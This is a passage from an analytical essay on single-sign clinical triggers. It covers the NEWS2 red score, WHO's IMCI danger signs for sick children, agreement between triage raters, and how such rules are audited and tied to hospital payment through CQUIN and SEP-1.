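Even so, they described the red score as a clinical recommendation rather than a statistical one, and wrote that it would be wrong not to escalate care for a patient with, for example, a severely abnormal blood pressure. They objected to the cut-offs, which they considered too mild. Only one red score, a temperature of 35.0°C or below, carried a significantly higher risk than a total of 5, and only for cardiac arrest. They suggested setting a separate, more extreme limit for each vital sign, perhaps where the risk matches that of a total of 5. Alternatively, hospitals could keep the hourly readings after a red score but not require a call.

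### The 2017 revision

The Royal College of Physicians cited these findings in its revision, *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), but adopted neither suggestion. It kept the red-score cut-offs for the existing readings and still required a review, but moved the red score to its own "low–medium" level of risk, ranked below a total score of 5.

On the ward, the response to a red score differs little from the response to a total of 5 or more. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017), a nurse who finds a red score informs the patient's medical team, who review the patient and decide whether to escalate. For a total of 5 or more, the nurse informs the team immediately and requests an urgent assessment, and the patient should be cared for somewhere with monitoring facilities. Both patients have readings at least every hour. The main report still describes the review after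 a red score as urgent, but Chart 4 does not. The nurse still has to contact a doctor after a red score, so the revision made the extra calls less urgent but did not reduce their number.

The College described a lone red score as "very unusual". In Portsmouth, about one set of readings in 26 included a red score but totalled only 3 or 4.

The same revision added a new way to get a red score. Under the 2012 rules, a patient who was awake but newly disoriented counted as alert and scored 0 for consciousness. Under NEWS2, new confusion scores 3. Consciousness can only score 0 or 3, so new confusion alone is enough to require a review. If staff cannot tell whether the confusion is new, they must assume that it is.

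The main reason was sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which confusion can be an early sign. Doctors had recently introduced a sepsis score called qSOFA, which counts fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. A patient with two of the three is at high risk. Because confusion scores 3 points on NEWS2, a confused patient with either of the other signs also reaches a total of at least 5. The College reported a small check at University College London Hospital, where all 60 consecutive patients with signs of infection and at least two qSOFA signs scored 5 or more on NEWS2.

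This is good evidence for including confusion in the total score, but it gives little information about patients whose only abnormal sign is confusion. The Portsmouth figures don't identify these patients, because staff there recorded only whether patients were alert, responded to voice, responded to pain or did not respond. The new rule can only have increased the number of red scores, probably most on wards with many patients who have dementia, where staff often can't tell whether confusion is new.

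The College made red scores less common for patients with chronic lung disease who retain carbon dioxide. Too much oxygen can harm these patients, so doctors aim for an oxygen saturation of 88% to 92%. On the ordinary scale, anything up to 91% is a red score, even if it is within that target range. NEWS2 has a second scale for these patients, on which 88% to 92% scores 0. Staff may use it only if a blood test has confirmed the condition and a qualified clinician has decided to use it.

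### The red score since 2017

The Royal College of Physicians' web page *The National Early Warning Score* still lists NEWS2 as the latest version and warns against using the 2012 report in clinical practice, so the red score remains in force. The college's *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* (2020) gives the normal thresholds for escalation as a single score of 3 or a total of 5 or 7, which clinicians can adjust for individual patients after an assessment. It gives 60 minutes for assessing a patient with a new total of 5 or 6 and 30 minutes for 7 or more, but sets no time for a red score.

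The 2020 guidance also shows a practical advantage of single signs. If staff lack the equipment for one reading, they cannot calculate the total score, but one extreme reading can still trigger a response. If they have the equipment but cannot get a reading, they must respond immediately.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the College added another single-sign trigger outside the score. NEWS2 gives 2 points for any use of extra oxygen, regardless of the amount, so a COVID-19 patient's oxygen needs could rise sharply with little change in the total. The College told staff to call a competent clinical decision-maker whenever such a patient needed more oxygen. This trigger caught a change that the score could not measure, which is a stronger reason for a single-sign rule than the general argument that extreme values matter.

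Williams (2024), who chaired both NEWS committees, called total scores "vastly superior" to a single high score for detecting deterioration early. The comparison appears in *The National Early Warning Score*, slides for a College conference, where the only words beside the single high score are "Odd - Why?". That note presents a red score as a reason to look for an explanation, whereas a total of 5 is a reason for concern. By 2024, 95% of acute hospitals and every ambulance service in the NHS used NEWS.

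The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, gives the red score more weight when staff suspect an infection. *Suspected sepsis in people aged 16 or over* (2025) recommends that staff request a high-priority review if one reading contributes 3 points (section *Evaluating risk*). If the reviewing clinician thinks the infection probably caused that reading, NICE tells staff to raise the patient's risk by at least one level. A patient with a total of 5 or 6 would then receive the care recommended for high risk, which normally begins at 7.

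In *NEWS2 score for assessing the patient at risk of deterioration* (2019), the Royal College of General Practitioners accepted that red-flag systems based on single readings predict less well than NEWS2 in hospitals and ambulances. It still declined to recommend NEWS2 for general practice because nobody had validated it there. Many practices would also have needed better oximeters, at about £600 each. Family doctors therefore continued to rely mainly on judgement and single readings.

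### Staff and family concern

Staff concern is a trigger that needs no measurement. Since 2012, the College has told staff that concern about a patient should always override NEWS if they think care should be escalated. A patient with a total of 0 can therefore get an urgent review because a nurse is concerned about him.

Worry alone is enough reason to call for help, but a nurse who thinks the score exaggerates how ill a patient is may not simply ignore it. According to the Royal College of Physicians, that nurse should refer the decision to someone more senior, and staff who do not act on a score should write down why. These rules protect patients from overconfident staff and create a record that the hospital can produce later.

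Relatives have a smaller role in NEWS2. They often know a patient's usual mental state far better than a nurse who met the patient that morning, and under the 2020 guidance staff can check for new confusion by asking a relative whether the patient is more confused than usual. If the relative says yes, the patient scores 3 and must be assessed by a clinician.

Martha's Rule gives families in England a more direct trigger. It is named after Martha Mills, who died of sepsis in 2021, aged 13, after staff at King's College Hospital in London failed to act on her parents' concerns. NEWS would not have applied to her, because it covers only patients aged 16 and over. NHS England began introducing the rule in 2024. Hospitals ask patients or their families every day how the patient is doing. Staff, patients and relatives can request an urgent review by a different team at any hour. The rule sets no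 threshold for how worried a relative has to be, so it is very easy to teach. Hospitals can also log each call, which makes worry easier to audit.

### Deaths under rapid response systems

Detecting more patients helps only if fewer of them die. The largest randomised test of single-sign triggers is the MERIT trial, which Hillman and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2005. Twelve Australian hospitals introduced a medical emergency team, which staff could call if a patient had a single trigger sign or if they were seriously worried, while eleven others continued as before. Calls rose to 8.7 per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the other hospitals. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care was 5.3 per 1,000 with the new team and 5.9 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

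The trial does not show that the triggers are useless, because staff often did not call the team when a patient met the criteria. The other hospitals also already had cardiac arrest teams, which staff sometimes called to patients who had not arrested.

Later reviews differ on whether rapid response systems reduce hospital deaths. Maharaj, Raffaele and Wendon pooled 29 studies in 2015 and found that hospital deaths among adults were about 13% lower with these systems. But most of those studies compared hospitals before and after a change, and death rates may have been falling for other reasons. McGaughey and colleagues gave more weight to randomised trials in their 2021 Cochrane review and found, with low certainty, little or no difference in deaths.

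The evidence for NEWS has the same weakness. Williams's slides mention regional reports that deaths from sepsis and acute illness fell by 20%, and cardiac arrests by 50%, after hospitals introduced it. But they also describe hospitals reorganising their round-the-clock emergency cover at the same time, which could explain much of the improvement. The Royal College of Physicians foresaw this difficulty in 2012, noting that a good score can appear to fail if the clinical response is poor. None of these reports compares deaths under NEWS with and without the red score, so nobody knows how many lives the extra calls save.

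## Teaching: rules that staff with little training can apply

Many of the people who check sick children for danger signs have trained for a year or less, compared with several years for a nurse who fills in a NEWS chart, and have no doctor on site to ask. If organisations adopt simple rules because they are easy to teach, the evidence for this should be clearest where such staff work.

An experienced paediatrician judges how ill a child is from many cues at once, such as colour, breathing and response to the mother. This judgement takes years to learn and is hard to write down. A danger-sign rule replaces it with a few signs that a worker can see or ask about, each of which leads to the same action. The worker does not need to know why a child has stopped drinking, because severe pneumonia, meningitis and severe malaria all call for referral. A nurse or community health worker can then do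 triage that would otherwise need a doctor.

IMCI's designers kept its scope narrow so that staff with few skills could manage the main causes of childhood illness and death without an overly complex guideline, according to *Digitalizing Clinical Guidelines* (Beynon, Guérin et al., 2023). Some clinics rely on people with even less training than the designers assumed. *Management of severely ill children at first-level health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa* (Simoes, Peterson et al., 2003), a study of clinics in Uganda, Tanzania and Niger, notes that auxiliaries and nursing assistants may be the only staff present, although they have no formal authority to treat severely ill children.

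### The IMCI chart step by step

Take an invented 18-month-old girl who had a convulsion this morning. She has a fever but is now alert and drinking well. A health worker using the chart goes through these steps:

1. The worker checks for the general danger signs. He asks the mother about drinking, vomiting and convulsions, and looks at how alert the girl is. She has one sign, the convulsion.
2. He asks about four main symptoms in a fixed order: cough or difficult breathing, diarrhoea, fever and ear problems. For each one present, he asks a few more questions and then looks, listens or feels for particular signs. If she had a cough, for example, he would count her breaths.
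3. He checks for malnutrition, anaemia and HIV.
4. He matches his findings to a coloured box. Pink means urgent referral, yellow means treatment at the clinic, and green means care at home. Fever with any general danger sign is pink.
5. He gives the first treatments and sends her to hospital.

Convulsions in feverish toddlers are often harmless, and the girl's case is typical of those that the danger signs identify. Simoes and colleagues followed 7,195 children aged two months to five years at 19 clinics. Only 226 (3.1%) had a general danger sign, and for 151 of these the sign was a convulsion. Nearly nine in ten of the children with convulsions were neither lethargic nor unconscious.

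The general danger signs are also the easiest part of the chart, but most referrals come from other parts of it. In the same clinics, 691 children (9.6%) met the criteria for urgent referral, about three times as many as had a general danger sign. The others qualified through classifications such as severe malnutrition or severe anaemia, which take more skill to recognise. *The Integrated Management of Childhood Illness in Western Uganda* (Kolstad, 1997) found a similar pattern among 1,226 children at a district hospital's outpatient department, where 8% had a danger sign and 16% needed urgent referral under the chart.

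The chart's order is easy to teach because each symptom is a short module with its own questions, examination and classification. It is less natural to use because, as Beynon and colleagues point out, clinicians usually ask all their questions before starting the examination.

### Cutting twelve signs to seven

WHO's early versions were longer. According to *An evaluation of clinical indicators for severe paediatric illness* (1997), its Sick Child Charts, the forerunner of IMCI, called for referral if a child had any one of 13 signs. Babies under two months had a separate chart, which did little to narrow down referrals. In the clinics that Simoes and colleagues studied, 308 of 415 young infants met its criteria for referral.

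The Young Infants Clinical Signs Study aimed to find a better list of signs. *Clinical signs that predict severe illness in children under age 2 months* (Carlin and Darmstadt, 2008) reports on 8,889 sick infants brought to health facilities in Bangladesh, Bolivia, Ghana, India and South Africa. A trained health worker recorded 31 symptoms and signs for each infant. An expert paediatrician then independently judged whether the infant had a severe illness that required admission. Twelve signs predicted severe illness in the first week of life. The table gives the odds ratio for each, which is the odds of severe illness in infants with the sign divided by the odds in infants without it.

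| Sign in the first week of life | Odds ratio | Kept in the final list? |
|---|---|---|
| History of convulsions | 15.4 | Yes |
| Stiff limbs | 15.1 | No |
| Blue skin or lips | 13.7 | No |
| Slow return of colour to pressed skin | 10.5 | No |
| History of difficulty feeding | 10.0 | Yes |
| Temperature below 35.5°C | 9.2 | Yes |
| Severe chest indrawing | 8.9 | Yes |
| Movement only when stimulated | 6.9 | Yes |
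| Lethargy | 3.5 | No |
| Temperature of 37.5°C or more | 3.4 | Yes |
| Grunting | 2.9 | No |
| 60 or more breaths a minute | 2.7 | Yes |

A rule that refers any infant with at least one of the twelve signs had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 74%. The researchers then cut the list to seven, mainly by dropping the rarer signs. They dropped three of the four strongest predictors and kept the weakest, fast breathing. This makes sense when one sign is enough for referral, because few ill infants have a rare sign, however strongly it predicts illness. With seven signs, the rule had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 75%.

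The shorter list therefore misses 15 of every 100 severely ill newborns, compared with 13 for the full list, and wrongly flags 25 of every 100 others, compared with 26. If 10% of sick newborns are severely ill, using the full list on 1,000 sick newborns would find about two more severely ill babies and raise about nine more false alarms. These figures are rough because the published percentages are rounded, but four or five false alarms are worth accepting to find one severely ill newborn. Accuracy alone was a good reason to keep all twelve signs. The argument for dropping five was that workers would have less to learn and check, which makes this one of the clearest examples of signs being chosen for ease of teaching.

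The researchers also proposed using the same seven signs for all infants under two months, although earlier work in Kenya had suggested that the most useful signs change after the first week of life. In infants aged 7 to 59 days, the seven signs had a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 79%, so they missed about a quarter of the severely ill. A separate list for older infants might have done better, but workers would have had to learn both lists and remember which to use.

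### Agreement with doctors

In older children, IMCI assessments of who needed hospital care matched doctors' assessments much less often. *Evaluation of an algorithm for integrated management of childhood illness* (Perkins, Zucker and colleagues, 1997) compared a minimally trained health worker in Kenya, using a draft of the chart, with a physician. *Evaluation of an algorithm for the integrated management of childhood illness* (Weber, Mulholland and colleagues, 1997) made a similar comparison in the Gambia between a trained field worker and a paediatrician.

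| Study | Children | Share of the doctor's cases that the rule caught | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 1,795 aged 2 months to 5 years | 42% | 94% |
| The Gambia | 440 aged 2 months to 5 years | 45% | – |
| Young Infants study, seven signs | 5,712 aged 7 to 59 days | 74% | 79% |
| Young Infants study, seven signs | 3,177 aged 0 to 6 days | 85% | 75% |

Part of the difference comes from where each rule sets its limits. The list for young infants includes mild signs, such as a temperature of 37.5°C, so it catches more ill babies but also gives more false alarms. Looser limits can't explain the whole difference, though, because the average of sensitivity and specificity was also higher in newborns, at 80% compared with 68% in Kenya.

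The Young Infants researchers also had an advantage because they chose their signs using the same newborns on whom they reported the 85%. The African teams tested a chart that WHO had already drafted, which left out about one in seven of the main complaints in Kenya and the skin rashes seen in a fifth of the Gambian children. The Gambian paediatrician also had laboratory tests and, when needed, chest X-rays. Doctors with a ward close by may admit a child just to observe her, which no list of danger signs would predict. WHO changed the chart after the Kenyan test, so the 42% does not apply to the current version.

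Poor training is a less likely explanation. In rural Bangladesh, community health workers and a physician separately assessed 288 newborns using the same 20-sign algorithm. The workers identified 91% of the babies whom the physician classified as having very severe disease, and correctly ruled it out in 95% of the others. This comparison measures how well the workers applied the rule. The Kenyan one also depends on how well the rule matches a doctor's judgement, so workers can apply a rule well and still miss many children whom a doctor would admit.

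The other classifications in the Kenyan test show how inaccurate an easy rule can be. The draft identified every child with malaria, but its specificity was 0% because it put all the other children in the same category. Few rules are easier to teach than treating every child with a fever for malaria, and in that district two-thirds of the children did carry the parasite. Weber and colleagues warned that the same approach would lead to considerable over-treatment where malaria is less common. By contrast, the classification for dehydration, which requires a combination of signs, had a specificity of 98% but a sensitivity of only 51%.

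### Short courses and fading skills

The standard IMCI course lasts 11 days. According to Goga, Muhe and colleagues (2009), in *Results of a multi-country exploratory survey of approaches and methods*, it should have at most four trainees per facilitator and devote at least 30% of the time to practising on patients. Eleven days is short compared with a medical degree, but long for a clinic with two nurses. Many countries have shortened the course to save money and get staff back to work sooner. *Improving health worker performance* cites a systematic review that found the full course somewhat more effective, although by how much was unclear.

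*Evaluation the Effectiveness of Abridged IMNCI (7-Day) Course v Standard (11-Day) Course* (Ariff, Sadiq and colleagues, 2021) compared 58 people in Pakistan who took the 7-day course with 46 who took the standard 11-day course. Knowledge scores rose by 32 points out of 100 after the short course and 29 after the standard one, and clinical skills scores rose by 24 and 23. Six months later, knowledge scores had fallen by 12 points in the short-course group and 6 in the standard group, and skills scores had fallen by 6 and 9. The short course cost about $525 per person, and the standard course $825.

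The two courses may therefore be about equally good, and staff forget much of what they learn on either. But the researchers did not assign people to the courses at random, and they retested only 61 of the 104. Four-fifths of the trainees were doctors, so the results show little about how fast an auxiliary learns or forgets the chart.

Training seems to help on average. *Does Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (IMCI) Training Improve the Skills*, a meta-analysis of 26 studies, found that trained workers were more likely to classify illnesses correctly, though the benefit varied with how well staff performed before training.

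### How often staff check the signs

Teaching staff the danger signs helps only if they then check for them. Krüger, Heinzel-Gutenbrunner and Ali (2017), in *Adherence to the integrated management of childhood illness guidelines*, analysed surveys in which observers watched 2,006 health workers assess 6,856 children. The observers noted whether staff asked about three of the danger signs (feeding problems, vomiting and convulsions). Staff asked about all three for 11% of children in Namibia, 11% in Kenya, 14% in Tanzania and 31% in Uganda. They checked for fever far more often, in 73% to 97% of children.

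These figures may understate how well staff did, since a nurse who can see a child breastfeeding doesn't need to ask whether the child can drink. But staff asked least often about convulsions, which a nurse can't know about without asking.

Recent retraining helped. The table gives the share of children whom staff checked for all three signs.

| Country | Retrained in the past 12 months | Retrained 13 to 36 months ago | No retraining |
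|---|---|---|---|
| Namibia | 25% | 15% | 8% |
| Kenya | 21% | 12% | 8% |
| Tanzania | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Uganda | 32% | 32% | 24% |

Even recently retrained staff left out part of the check for at least two-thirds of children. Doctors were not reliably better than other staff. In Tanzania they covered all three signs for 7% of children, while clinicians with less training did so for 16%. These doctors could almost certainly learn three questions, so time, habit and supervision probably matter more than how easy the rule is to learn.

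Stronger support can raise these rates. In Ethiopia, Miller, Amouzou and colleagues observed community health workers who had a year of basic training and a six-day course on childhood illness (*Integrated Community Case Management of Childhood Illness in Ethiopia*, 2014). Supervisors had visited most of their health posts in the previous three months. The workers checked 62% of children for all four general danger signs and correctly managed 64% overall.

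In Ethiopia, however, workers correctly managed only 34% of severely ill children and referred only 54% of the children who needed referral. In a 1998 evaluation in western Kenya, community health workers adequately treated 58% of severely ill children and only 28% of moderately ill ones. In the 1999 and 2001 evaluations, they adequately treated about three-quarters of moderately ill children, but only 36% and 39% of severely ill ones. In Ethiopia and in the two later Kenyan evaluations, workers did worst with severely ill children, whom the danger signs are meant to identify.

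Miller and colleagues suggest that the Ethiopian workers may have kept children at the health post because they doubted that the families would go to hospital. Such doubts are reasonable, since in rural Uganda only 63 of 227 referred children had completed the referral within two weeks. Lack of money was the main reason the others had not. Workers may also follow the rule less as they gain experience. *Referral Patterns of Community Health Workers Diagnosing and Treating Malaria* suggests that Ugandan workers who saw many sick children referred fewer of them partly because they had come to trust their own judgement about when it was safe not to refer. They had begun to weigh one finding against another, which a single-sign rule is meant to prevent.

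### Effects on child deaths

Researchers have tested whether IMCI saves lives, but only as a whole programme that includes training, drug supplies, supervision and sometimes home visits. Gera, Shah and colleagues (2016) found four suitable studies for their Cochrane review, *Integrated management of childhood illness (IMCI) strategy for children under five*. In a randomised trial in Bangladesh, child deaths were 13% lower with IMCI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 32% lower to 10% higher. In a non-randomised comparison in Tanzania, deaths were also 13% lower, with an interval from 28% lower to 5% higher.

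The Bangladeshi trial is less impressive in absolute terms, because deaths fell from 43 to 27 per 1,000 live births in the IMCI areas but also fell from 45 to 31 in the comparison areas. The organisers also added village health workers midway, after early results showed that families were using the services less than hoped.

When Gera and colleagues combined the Bangladeshi trial with one from India, deaths were 15% lower (confidence interval 7% to 22%). More than 90% of the participants came from the Indian trial, in which workers visited newborns at home. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as low.

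The Bangladeshi and Tanzanian studies were part of a multi-country evaluation of IMCI that also covered Brazil. According to *Effect of Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (IMCI) on health worker performance*, trained staff in north-east Brazil gave significantly better care than untrained staff. Better care in the clinic could plausibly reduce deaths, but it can't help children who never reach the clinic or who leave with a referral their families can't afford.

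The evidence is weaker still for community workers who treat several childhood illnesses outside clinics. Cochrane's *Integrated community case management of childhood illness in low- and middle-income countries* (2021) found that such programmes probably increase the share of families who seek care by about two-thirds, compared with ordinary clinics alone. It found little or no effect on newborn deaths, and the evidence on deaths among older children was too uncertain to judge. If teachable rules mainly bring care to places that had none, their benefit depends heavily on what the worker can do after spotting a sign.

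### Agreement between raters

If a rule is teachable, two people who apply it to the same patient should usually reach the same answer. A study published in 2007 tested this on the general wards of one hospital. Four raters examined each of 114 patients, using a set of single-sign calling criteria and two scores, the simpler ASSIST and the more complex MEWS. Raters agreed with each other most often when using the single-sign criteria, less often with ASSIST, and least often with MEWS. They also agreed better on whether a patient had triggered a call than on the exact score.

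Staff can disagree about a single-sign trigger only when a patient is close to the limit, whereas a score has several boundaries for each vital sign. For example, if one nurse counts a patient's pulse at 109 and another at 112, the first reading scores 1 point on NEWS and the second scores 2, so the totals differ. Neither reading would trigger a call under the Australian criteria, which require one at 140.

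But percentage agreement makes rules that flag few patients look more reliable than they are. If two raters each flag 5% of patients at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them, because most patients will be flagged by neither. Researchers often use kappa instead, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two random raters would have a kappa of 0, while the Bangladeshi health workers and their physician reached 0.85. The ranking of the three ward systems used percentage agreement, so it probably overstates the advantage of the single-sign criteria.

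A short rule can still be hard to teach. The Emergency Severity Index, the most widely used triage system in American emergency departments, has only five levels. Nurses give the top two to patients who need immediate treatment or are at high risk. ACEP Now's *Data driven approach yields new approach for emergency department triage* explains that they choose among the other three by predicting how many tests and treatments the patient will need. Between 50% and 70% of patients end up in the middle level. Nurses can't observe future needs, so they have to rely on experience to predict them.

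*Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments* (2023), a study led by the emergency physician Dana Sax, compared the triage levels nurses assigned in 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian departments with the patients' outcomes. Nurses under-triaged 3.3% of visits and over-triaged 28.9%. They assigned the top two levels to only 65.9% of the patients who later needed life-stabilising treatment. Black patients were 18.5% more likely than White patients to be under-triaged, after adjustment for other differences. In Relias Media's *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*, Sax says such disparities arise partly because the system is subjective.

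The results for children were worse. *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024) covered more than a million visits. MDedge reported that nurses triaged only 34.1% of them correctly, over-triaging 58.5% and under-triaging 7.4%. ALiEM's *Mistriaging of pediatric mental health conditions with ESI* describes a newer study by Hoffmann and colleagues, which examined 78,411 children's visits to several hospitals for behavioural health problems. Errors were again common, especially for some groups of children.

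These error rates come from comparing triage decisions with later events, so they do not measure how often two nurses agree. Nurses with the same habits could agree closely and still make the same mistakes. Some of the over-triage may be reasonable caution, because a nurse has to decide before anyone knows how the visit will turn out.

### When a computer does the arithmetic

One objection is that simplicity no longer matters much, because a tablet or an electronic record can add up a score instantly and without mistakes. On this view, a hospital can have the accuracy of NEWS or a machine-learning score without teaching anyone to calculate it.

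The objection is right about the arithmetic, since correcting the raters' sums in the 2007 ward study improved agreement between them. But it did not make individual raters more consistent when they assessed the same patient twice, and agreement between raters on most of the vital signs was only fair or moderate. A computer would add up the scores correctly, but it could still give the same patient two different scores if staff entered two different breathing rates.

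In a trial in Burkina Faso, Sarrassat, Lewis and colleagues (2021, *An Integrated eDiagnosis Approach (IeDA) versus standard IMCI*) tested a tablet that guided health workers through the IMCI chart. Staff also received six days of training and monthly supervision visits. They completed 95% of the danger-sign checks, compared with 34% in the districts without tablets. IMCI has no score to add up, so the tablet helped by prompting staff to ask each question.

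Checking improved more than the later steps of the consultation did. Staff with tablets correctly identified 12 of 16 children with a danger sign, while staff in the other districts identified 14 of 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Prescriptions matched the diagnosis in 77% of cases with tablets and 78% without. The tablet made sure that workers recorded an answer about lethargy, but they still had to recognise it in the child.

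Software also creates new work for the people who write the rules. Beynon and colleagues compared four digital versions of IMCI and found that they differed markedly, although all started from the same guidance. Staff using the paper chart are supposed to look for any bacterial cause of fever, for example, but the chart has no clear criteria for finding one. A programmer has to write an exact rule for what a nurse would otherwise judge case by case.

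Automation therefore weakens the case for single-sign triggers most on well-equipped wards, where staff already enter vital signs into a computer, and least in villages, where a worker may have no equipment and the hard part is getting the child to hospital. Ease of teaching explains the danger signs in IMCI well, but it explains the red score in NEWS poorly, because nurses have to learn that score on top of the total score.

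## Audit: how a yes-or-no trigger becomes a measured standard

Managers, regulators and insurers rarely see staff at the bedside, so they judge triage from the records, using the rule as a measured standard. Staff record the patient's signs, what they did and when. An auditor compares those actions with the ones the rule requires for those signs and calculates a compliance rate, which is the share of cases in which staff followed the rule. Someone then attaches a consequence to the rate, such as a payment, an inspection finding or feedback to the ward.

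### Auditing six patients

In this invented example, an auditor checks the charts of six patients from one night on a ward against three rules. The breathing rule requires nurses to call the emergency team within 30 minutes if a patient takes more than 30 breaths a minute. The score rule sets the same time limit for a NEWS2 total of 7 or more. The worry rule requires nurses to call if they are worried.

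| Patient | Breaths a minute | NEWS2 total | Nurse's note | Call to team | Breathing rule | Score rule | Worry rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 5 | – | After 10 minutes | Followed | Not relevant | Probably followed |
| B | 32 | 3 | – | None | Broken | Not relevant | Unclear |
| C | 22 | 8 | – | After 20 minutes | Not relevant | Followed | Probably followed |
| D | 31 | 9 | – | After 95 minutes | Broken | Broken | Unclear |
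| E | 18 | 1 | "Grey, not himself" | None | Not relevant | Not relevant | Probably broken |
| F | 16 | 0 | – | None | Not relevant | Not relevant | Unclear |

Nurses followed the breathing rule for one of three patients and the score rule for one of two. A second auditor would get the same figures. Nobody could calculate a rate for the worry rule, because nurses don't write down every worry. If patient E's nurse had not recorded that he looked grey, she would have passed the audit.

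The score rule is as easy to audit as the breathing rule, because both have a fixed threshold and a time limit. Ease of audit is therefore a reason to prefer explicit rules to free judgement, but little reason to prefer a single-sign trigger to a score.

A single-sign trigger has a small advantage in audit, as it does at the bedside, when readings are missing. On one surgical ward in Oxford that used paper charts, 15% of 16,795 sets of readings lacked at least one of the five vital signs, usually temperature. Without a temperature, an auditor often can't tell whether the total score would have reached the threshold.

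Patient E may be the sickest of the six. If he dies the next morning, an audit of the breathing rule or the score rule will not count his care as a failure.

### Paying English hospitals for NEWS2 records

The NHS made a small part of hospital income depend on meeting targets, including targets for recording NEWS2 scores, through a scheme called Commissioning for Quality and Innovation (CQUIN). In April 2018 NHS Improvement told acute hospitals and ambulance services to take steps by June to adopt NEWS2, in a safety alert titled *Resources to support the safe adoption of the revised National Early Warning Score*. The alert also mentioned a new CQUIN indicator linked to NEWS2. NHS England's *Commissioning for Quality and Innovation* (2020) included the recording of NEWS2 scores for critical care admissions in its 2020/21 list. The NHS suspended CQUIN during the COVID-19 pandemic and resumed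 it in April 2022 (NHS England, 2022).

The definition changed considerably between NHS England's *CQUIN scheme for 2022/23* (2022) and its *CQUIN scheme for 2023/24* (2023), but both versions covered adults moved unexpectedly to critical care.

| | 2022/23 | 2023/24 |
|---|---|---|
| Where patients came from | Wards | Wards and emergency departments |
| What the notes had to contain | NEWS2 score, time of escalation, time of response | The same, plus the time of deterioration and a management plan |
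| Time limit for the response | None | 60 minutes for a total of 5 or 6, 30 minutes for 7 or more |
| Senior response | Not required | Within a further 60 minutes if a patient with a new total of 7 or more had not improved |
| Compliance at which payment began | 20% | 10% |
| Compliance for full payment | 60% | 30% |

In the first year, a case counted as a success if staff recorded the times, even if the hospital took six hours to respond to the patient. In the second year, the response had to be prompt, but NHS England halved the target, so a hospital could receive the full payment by meeting the standard for three patients in ten.

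All the CQUIN targets together were worth 1.25% of the fixed part of a hospital's contract, according to *Quality link in payment system here to stay*, an article by the Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA). With five equally weighted targets, each was worth 0.25%. For a hospital with a fixed contract of £400 million, that is £1 million. The share it kept was:

(compliance − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

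With 22% compliance in 2023/24, the hospital would have kept (22 − 10) / (30 − 10), or 60%, of the money and repaid £400,000. Chance could also affect the result, because hospitals with many eligible patients could audit a random sample of 100 records each quarter. If the true rate was 25%, the year's sample would usually give a figure between 21% and 29%, so the hospital could keep anything from about £540,000 to £960,000 for the same care.

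The indicator defined deterioration as a new and sustained NEWS2 total of 5 or more, so a red score on a single sign did not count on its own. That trigger also has no official time limit for auditors to check.

The indicator also covered only patients who reached critical care. It would not have counted a patient with a total of 9 who waited all night for a doctor and died on the ward, or one whom a doctor saw within ten minutes and treated successfully there. False alarms did not affect payment either.

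HFMA's *CQUIN clawback to be withdrawn in 2024/25* reported a proposal to stop taking money back from hospitals that missed their targets. In August 2026, NHS England's *Commissioning for Quality and Innovation* page still listed the mandatory payment scheme as paused, with optional indicators in its place.

Audits without payment continued, and they can still change how a hospital is staffed if managers take the results seriously. In June 2024 the Society for Acute Medicine collected data on 9,913 patients at 159 UK hospitals and found that 73.3% of unplanned admissions had an early warning score within 30 minutes of arrival. Calderdale and Huddersfield NHS Foundation Trust audited patients with an early warning score of 5 or 6 and found that senior staff did not consistently review them within an hour. The trust responded by planning a new team for these patients from April 2024, according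 to its *Quality Account 2023 2024*.

### The American sepsis measure

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US federal agency that runs Medicare, audits sepsis care with a measure called SEP-1. A patient meets its definition of severe sepsis when three things appear within six hours of each other: a clinician's note of suspected infection, at least two general signs of inflammation such as fever or a fast pulse, and at least one sign of organ failure such as low blood pressure. The moment all three are present is called "time zero".

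Staff then have three hours to give broad-spectrum antibiotics, take blood cultures and measure lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Patients with low blood pressure or very high lactate also need a large volume of fluid within those three hours. If their blood pressure stays low, they need drugs to raise it. Hospitals call these steps a bundle, and a patient's care passes only if staff complete every step that applies.

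An all-or-nothing measure is hard to pass. If five steps apply and staff complete each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, 59% of patients will receive the full bundle. With eight steps, the figure is 43%. The sickest patients need the most steps, so their care is the most likely to fail the measure, even if staff treat everyone equally well.

CMS introduced SEP-1 in 2015 and at first paid hospitals just for reporting their results. In 2023 it announced that the results would affect payment. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *SEP-1 does not affect mortality, study suggests*, hospitals could lose money from fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. The payment programme covers many other measures, so SEP-1 determines only part of the sum at stake.

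### Do patients benefit from SEP-1?

Several medical societies and patient groups support SEP-1, crediting it with greater awareness of sepsis and better outcomes. Their best evidence is a study by Townsend and colleagues, in which Medicare patients who received the full bundle died less often than those who did not. Critics argue that the groups differed from the start. *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance* (Ford, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) reviews 17 studies, and the table gives four of the larger or more careful ones.

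| Comparison | Hospitals | Deaths | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare patients with and without the full bundle | 3,241 | 21.7% with, 30.3% without | 5.7 percentage points lower with it |
| Adults with and without the full bundle | 4 | 16.6% with, 19.5% without | 0.1 points, easily due to chance |
| Patients before and after SEP-1 began | 11 | 4.9% before, 4.2% after | 0.1 points from the expected trend |
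| Patients before and after SEP-1 began | 114 | 20.3% before, 20.4% after | No detectable change |

Five of the 12 studies that compared patients with and without the full bundle found fewer deaths with it. Only one of the five before-and-after studies found a benefit, and the hospital in that study had launched a broader sepsis programme at the same time. None of the 17 studies was a randomised trial, and the reviewers rated none as having a low risk of bias.

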